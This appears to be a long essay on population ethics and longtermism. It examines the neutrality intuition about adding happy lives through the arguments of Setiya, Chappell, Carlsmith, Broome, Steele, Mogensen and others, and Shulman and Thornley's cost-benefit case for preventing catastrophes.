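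The comparison shows that an argument from gladness needs the further premise that if a person would be glad to exist, this is a reason to create them. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on the forum, argued for something like this premise in 2021, the year before Setiya's review. He imagines a man named Wilbur who has a machine that can create Carlsmith in particular. Wilbur can see the whole life that would result, including its pains and disappointments. He can then either spend a few tedious hours operating the machine or take a pleasant walk to a café and not create Carlsmith. Carlsmith says that if Wilbur gave up the walk, he would thank Wilbur as he would thank someone who had saved his life, and would pay him if he accepted money.

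Carlsmith then imagines himself at the machine, deciding whether to create another man. The man would love being alive as much as Carlsmith does, so the golden rule supports doing for him what Carlsmith would want done for himself. Carlsmith uses a machine because gratitude to ordinary parents is less straightforward. Most parents wanted a child, not the particular child they got, so thanking them for your existence is a little like thanking a philanthropist who picked you at random to receive a million dollars.

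A commenter on Carlsmith's essay, drawing on the work of the philosopher Ralf Bader, objected that existence can't be better for someone than never existing. "Better for Joe," like "to the left of," relates two things. If Joe is missing from one of the two worlds, there is nothing in that world to compare, just as having no bank account differs from having an empty one. Carlsmith replies that creation might be good for a person without being better for them, an option he credits to McMahan, or that the comparison might make sense after all. He commits to neither, because he doesn't think a puzzle about "better for" should stop anyone from being grateful.

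Carlsmith's argument differs from Chappell's on what kind of reason we have to create people. Chappell says these reasons are impersonal, and he uses this to explain why helping an existing child matters more than having another. Carlsmith thinks we can have reason to create someone for that person's own sake. If so, Chappell can't explain why helping the existing child matters more just by saying that only existing people give us person-directed reasons. Carlsmith agrees that the pull towards helping existing people is stronger, and he doesn't claim that we owe it to possible people to create them.

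The reader's point about deprivation also applies to Wilbur, because if he goes for his walk, there is no Carlsmith to regret it. Chappell argued that the absence of anyone to regret the choice can't be decisive, in a long exchange with a reader named Noah, who sees nothing immoral in humanity dying out through universal birth control. Noah had said that he couldn't include people in his moral calculations in their absence. Chappell answered that Noah would then give him a lollipop even if doing so created many miserable people. Noah agreed that creating miserable people is wrong but still held that creating happy ones is neutral. This looks arbitrary to Chappell. He argues that if a miserable person's eventual regret is a reason not to create them, a happy person's eventual approval should be a reason to create them.

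Noah could have answered with Roberts's distinction between losses, provided that reasons about creating people come only from losses to people who will exist. Chappell and Carlsmith deny that premise. Noah ended by saying that he personally preferred a world of happy people to a barren rock, but did not think it morally preferable.

### Doing without a ranking

The reader who wrote a separate post rejects the claim that these are puzzles for everyone. The reader argues that they trouble people drawn to very formal theories, and that others can reject the assumptions behind the puzzles.

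The post begins with Beckstead and Thomas's paradox about risk. Someone with a year to live can exchange it for tickets. Holding *n* tickets gives a 0.999ⁿ chance of living 10ⁿ years, and otherwise the person dies immediately. Each extra ticket multiplies the possible years of life by ten and only slightly raises the risk of death, so each seems worth taking. But someone who takes 10,000 tickets has only about one chance in 22,000 of surviving. The author would let a random draw decide, after each ticket, whether to take another.

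A commenter named Alex replied that choosing a number of tickets in advance would achieve the same result with less uncertainty, and that either method eventually requires turning down an option that looks better. The author conceded that a fixed number was probably preferable, but denied having a general ranking of gambles. A gamble on utopia may turn out better or worse than the status quo, and the author saw no need to judge which is better overall.

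The author argues similarly about populations. Impossibility proofs in population ethics, such as those of the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, list several plausible conditions on a ranking of populations and show that no ranking can meet them all. The author thinks that some worlds are better than others and that it sometimes makes sense to compare the welfare of two populations. But the author denies being committed to an impartial ranking of total welfare that applies in every context, and so denies that the proofs show any inconsistency in those judgments. The author also doubts that slight changes in total welfare are always possible, as some of the arguments assume, and asks which real societies the bars in Parfit's diagrams represent. A reader of the draft of MacAskill's book had raised a similar doubt with him, finding something "bizarre" in the whole enterprise of ranking worlds.

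Chappell asked whether the author was really proposing that we do without moral theory. If the trouble lay only with very formal theories, a less formal one might still be complete, perhaps by allowing that some options are incommensurable. But the author offered judgments about particular worlds and a procedure for making choices. Decision theorists want a criterion for which gambles are worth taking, and Chappell said the post rejected the need for one instead of supplying one. The exchange ended with Chappell acknowledging that whether we need moral theory is a big question and saying that he would probably take a fixed number of tickets himself, though he couldn't justify refusing the next one.

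His answer defends the claim that every complete theory faces these puzzles, but it doesn't show that someone without a theory faces them too. A better reply would have been that particular judgments can also conflict. Suppose the author reads detailed descriptions of Parfit's three worlds and judges that A+ is at least as good as A, that Z is better than A+, and that A is better than Z. These judgments are inconsistent if "at least as good as" is transitive, and none of them requires ranking every possible population. This version of the argument also doesn't rely on a long series of slight changes. The author values coherence, and so would have to give up one of the judgments or decline to make it, which is the kind of choice Chappell says everyone faces.

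Another forum writer offers something closer to a rival theory, on which we should care mainly about what is best for people who exist or are sure to exist. When someone's existence depends on us, the theory requires only that we follow a minimal rule against disregarding their interests. The writer denies that a theory must identify what is best for both groups at once. The proposal gives a criterion for action without a single ranking of worlds, so Chappell couldn't dismiss it as a refusal to theorize. He would still object that it gives us no reason to prefer utopia to the rock.

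Setiya can't easily use the defence in the separate post, because he states neutrality as a general claim about what makes the world better, and he himself compares the losses from extinction and near-extinction.

### Setiya's later remarks

According to Long Now Boston's summary of his December 2022 talk, Setiya called longtermism a new version of utilitarianism that argues against favouring people near us in space or time. He credited it with drawing attention to our long-term responsibilities, but said it emphasizes hypothetical future goods over present harms and neglects systemic injustice. He also repeated his complaint that, under expected value theory, "tiny chances of extinction swamp the moral mathematics". The summary includes neither of Chappell's earlier objections, that MacAskill's longtermism is much weaker than total utilitarianism and that tiny probabilities cause trouble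 for every theory.

The talk does suggest an objection to the party, that it would cut short the human story and the progress towards a more just world that Setiya thinks we are obliged to continue. He did not present this as an answer to Chappell, and he does not appear to have answered him publicly since.

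## Whether neutrality would defeat longtermism

Someone can accept neutrality and still doubt that it defeats longtermism. In *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, Chappell grants that objections like Setiya's, if they worked, would give principled grounds for caring less about extinction than longtermists do. But most neutralists are not neutral about miserable lives, so they have reason to prevent futures of immense suffering, which effective altruists call s-risks. Chappell argues that if the chance of such a future isn't trivial, reducing it should plausibly be a key moral priority, and that is a form of longtermism.

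Chappell's footnoted objection, that voluntary extinction would then be the best outcome, is aimed at the same combination of views. Mogensen (2021), in *Do not go gentle*, answers an earlier version of it by the philosopher Nils Holtug. Mogensen points out that Holtug's argument assumes a bad thing plus a neutral thing must add up to a bad thing. He compares three outcomes:

- (5, –, –)
- (5, 1, 1)
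- (5, −1, 5)

The last outcome is plausibly better than the middle one, since one person is worse off by 2 and another is better off by 4. The first outcome is on a par with the middle one, because they differ only by the addition of good lives. If the first were better than the last, it would also be better than the middle one, which contradicts neutrality. So the first outcome isn't better than the last, even though the last contains a miserable person.

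Mogensen's reply works for neutralists who rely on parity, as Setiya does, but not for Roberts, who counts the misery in full but gives the happiness no weight. It also limits Chappell's point about suffering. On the benchmark rule, humanity's survival is worse than extinction if the future's total well-being is negative, and on a par with it if the total is positive. A future with astronomical misery and even more happiness is therefore no worse than extinction. Reducing the misery would still be an improvement if it left the number of people unchanged.

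### Better futures and present lives

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill says that someone who accepts neutrality might think it much more important to make the future good while civilization lasts than to make civilization last longer. They would still want to safeguard civilization, because that reduces the risk of death for people alive today, and they might still care about the loss of future art and science.

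The benchmark rule supports him on the quality of future lives. Suppose 8 trillion people will live whatever we do, at level 60 if good values prevail and at level 40 if bad ones become locked in. The rule subtracts each benchmark 8 trillion times from both totals, so the better future is ahead by 160 trillion units on every benchmark. According to Southan's *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'* (2022), MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves argue that such improvements can support even strong longtermism, the view that far-future effects matter most to the value of our options.

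The benefit to people alive today may also be large. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that it justifies far more spending on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters, even if future generations don't matter. They consider only catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people. Relying mainly on the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, they put the average American's risk of dying in one over the next decade at about 1 percent, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They propose measures for the US government, including prototype vaccines, laboratory safety, arms control and AI safety research. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

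Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five of every nine people, that reduction saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life saved, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, the reduction is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years lowers this to $646 billion. About 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans alive today, which is more than the measures cost.

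The figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgment, which Shulman and Thornley defend by asking whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in one of every thousand worlds like ours. They consider that a low bar. If the reduction were below about 0.077 points, the benefits to living Americans would not cover the full $400 billion. But the other assumptions are cautious, and Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate. With that estimate, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, the total benefit to Americans is more than 20 times the cost.

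Setiya could accept this argument, since he says we may be doing much less than we should about pandemics and nuclear war. The argument supports much of what longtermists want governments to do, but doesn't use longtermism as a premise.

### Greedy neutrality

Steele, a philosopher at the Australian National University, gives a different reply. She argues that neutrality has troubling long-term implications of its own. Her starting point is an argument from Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, that neutrality is greedy: neutral additions can cancel real gains or losses to other people, so that the whole change counts as neither better nor worse. She uses four outcomes:

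- D = (3, 4, –)
- E = (3, 4, 1)
- F = (3, 3, 3)
- G = (3, 3, –)

E adds one person with a life worth living to D, so the two are on a par. F is plausibly better than E, because it has a higher total (9 against 8) and everyone is equally well off. So F can't be worse than D. If it were, D would be better than F, and F is better than E, so D would be better than E, but D and E are on a par. Yet the second person has gone from 4 in D to 3 in F, and the only other change is the addition of someone whose existence is supposed to be neutral, so the new life has cancelled the second person's loss.

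The same thing can happen to a gain. F is on a par with G, since F differs from G only by adding a person at level 3. F is better than E, so E can't be better than G, even though going from G to E raises the second person from 3 to 4 and adds someone whose life is worth living.

The gain can be much larger than this. Suppose both original people go from 3 to 50 and a third person is born at level 1, giving (50, 50, 1). The population (3, 3, 100) is on a par with G, as it would be however good the third life was. If we rank populations of the same size by total well-being, (3, 3, 100) is better than (50, 50, 1), with a total of 106 against 101. So (50, 50, 1) isn't better than G, even though the two original people gain 94 units between them.

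In the summary of her talk, Steele is careful to say that future lives can offset losses to present people on this view, not that they outweigh them. This distinction matters for Setiya's choice between saving a million people and lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million. Suppose each person saved gains 40 units, each future person would live at level 80, and we apply the benchmark rule to expected totals. Saving the million is worth 40 million units on every benchmark. The 8 million expected future lives are worth 640 million on benchmark 0 and −160 million on benchmark 100. The options are therefore on a par, so neutrality removes the requirement to let the million die. But it doesn't imply the common-sense view that saving them is better.

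Broome's own example is global warming, which he expects to increase or reduce the future population considerably. He therefore thinks a neutralist must conclude that global warming is "probably not bad, but neutral." Steele says that Broome seems to assume a thoroughly person-affecting version of neutrality, and that ranking same-size populations by total well-being makes the view less greedy. Broome takes the problem as a reason to reject neutrality. But according to Harvard University's *John Broome, “Weighing Lives”*, a summary of one of his talks, he warned that without neutrality we would have to evaluate every future change in population, and practical problems like global warming would become intractable.

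### Peace and extinction on a par

Steele then considers Setiya's comparison of world peace, the death of 99 percent of people, and extinction. Under neutrality, the last two are plausibly on a par, which gives Setiya the small gap he wanted between them. But peace and extinction are also plausibly on a par, even though peace is an enormous gain for everyone now alive and the people born later would have excellent lives.

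To see this in numbers, suppose that peace gives the 8 billion people now alive a lifetime level of 80, with 8 trillion descendants at the same level. Extinction cuts the 8 billion off at 40. The totals, in trillions of units, are:

| Benchmark *c* | World peace | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 640.64 | 0.32 |
| 100 | −160.16 | −0.48 |

Peace is ahead on the low benchmark and behind on the high one. If the benchmarks have no upper limit, an outcome with more people can never be better than one with fewer, because a high enough benchmark always ranks the larger population lower. Peace would then be at best on a par with the death of 99 percent if fewer people would ever live after those deaths, even though Setiya takes it to be obvious that peace is better.

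The same reasoning applies to Shulman and Thornley's measures. Their cost-benefit analysis leaves out people who may never exist, so it still shows a benefit to the living. But preventing a catastrophe would also allow many more people to be born, and a neutralist who accepts Steele's assumptions couldn't say that preventing it makes the world better overall.

Steele's argument about peace and extinction assumes that we rank populations of the same size by total well-being and that the neutral range has no upper limit. A neutralist could reject either assumption.

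According to Steele, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz seems to defend a more moderate view with a limited range. In *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, Rabinowicz (2009) argues that neutrality survives Broome's criticisms if we interpret it correctly. With a range from 0 to 10, peace is better than extinction on every benchmark. But each of the 8 trillion future lives then adds at least 70 units, so extinction is again vastly worse than the death of 99 percent, as the longtermist holds. In this example, the range would have to end between 80 and 80.04 for the future lives to be neutral and peace still to be better than extinction, and Setiya has no reason to expect it to end there.

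Rejecting the ranking by totals looks more promising for him. Steele notes that Frick's work offers other ways to compare populations of the same size. The argument that peace isn't better than extinction relies on a third outcome, in which the 8 billion are cut off at 40 but 8 trillion later people live at level 1,000. This outcome is on a par with extinction and has a far higher total than peace. A neutralist who cares about equality, or who gives priority to people who will exist whatever we do, can deny that the third outcome is better than peace. But the level of 1,000 is arbitrary, and the neutralist would have to say the same if it were a million. So giving existing people some extra weight isn't enough. The neutralist would have to hold that no gain to the later people, however large, could make up for what the existing people lose.

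Roberts's distinction between losses does better here. The people now alive lose 40 units each if humanity goes extinct, and they exist in that outcome, so their losses count against it. The unborn don't exist there, so their losses don't count. Nobody loses anything in the peaceful future, so peace is better. However, the distinction weakens the case for improving the future. Large policies change who meets whom, and so who is born. If the 8 trillion people at level 40 are different people from the 8 trillion at level 60, nobody in the worse future would have been better off in the other, so nobody there has suffered a loss. This version of neutrality preserves Setiya's ranking of peace and extinction, but it removes MacAskill's reason for thinking that a neutralist would still have to care whether future lives go well.

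A neutralist could also find a reason to preserve humanity that doesn't depend on the number of lives. In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Frick considers the idea that we should sustain humanity because it has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. This resembles Setiya's concern for the human story. But adding a fixed amount of value for survival to the totals in the table wouldn't help, since some benchmark would be high enough to cancel it. The reason would have to guide our choices independently of the ranking.

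Steele later published her argument as a chapter, "Longtermism and Neutrality about More Lives", in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. *Neutrality about Longtermism and Danaë's Additions*, a student's response to the chapter, describes the same contrast between an unlimited range and a moderate one, whose upper limit is not much above zero. The student doubts that anyone could apply the moderate version, because it requires estimating how well off people in the far future will be.

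Steele advises critics of longtermism to leave population ethics alone. She compares longtermists to Peter Singer, who argued that if we should rescue a child from a pond at some sacrifice to ourselves, we should also give much more to the distant poor. In her view, critics would do better to dispute longtermism's new claim, that our ordinary choices regularly affect the far future in ways that matter this much.

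### The dispute over Plant's review

Effective altruists also disagree about how much neutrality would change their priorities. In *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, Plant (2023), who founded the Happier Lives Institute, calls neutrality a "severe challenge to longtermism" because it would make us indifferent to creating happy future generations. Plant also uses the point about identity to argue that if a policy means Bob is born instead of Angela, it hasn't made the future better for either of them, so it seems false that we can make future people's lives go better.

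A longtermist replied to Setiya on the EA Forum that the aim is to improve the future, whether or not this benefits anyone in particular. The longtermist imagined a government that secretly plants millions of landmines set to explode in 200 years. The policy changes who is born, so on a strict person-affecting view it may make nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been, but it is plainly wrong. The example is a reason not to dismiss the future altogether on the grounds that our choices change who is born. It doesn't show that adding happy people is good, since someone who accepts neutrality can compare two futures of the same size and prefer the one without landmines.

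The critic also argued that neutrality would only shift longtermists' priorities. They would spend less on preventing disasters that threaten only human extinction, possibly including pandemics, and more on preventing those that could leave people living badly for a very long time, such as an authoritarian state using AI to entrench its power. Plant replied that he had said neutrality weakens the case for longtermism, not that it eliminates the case. He still considered the challenge severe in practice, because longtermists mostly want to prevent existential catastrophe so that many happy generations can exist.

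Setiya and Plant disagree less than the word "severe" suggests. Both accept that neutrality removes much of the reason to prevent extinction, and Plant doesn't deny that other longtermist reasons remain. But Setiya's list of surviving priorities includes climate change, which Broome uses to show how "greedy" neutrality can be. If a policy changes how many people will live as well as how good their lives are, someone who accepts neutrality can't assume that improving those lives makes the whole outcome better.

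Plant also doubts that longtermism changes much in practice, since we already have reason to care about pandemics, wars and AI. Shulman and Thornley largely agree about government policy. They argue that funding whatever passes a cost-benefit test would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss. The main exceptions are projects that do little for anyone alive today, especially refuges to help civilization recover after a catastrophe. They think governments should fund these as far as citizens are willing to pay for them. Someone willing to pay only because a recovery would allow trillions of happy people to exist would lose that reason if they accepted neutrality.
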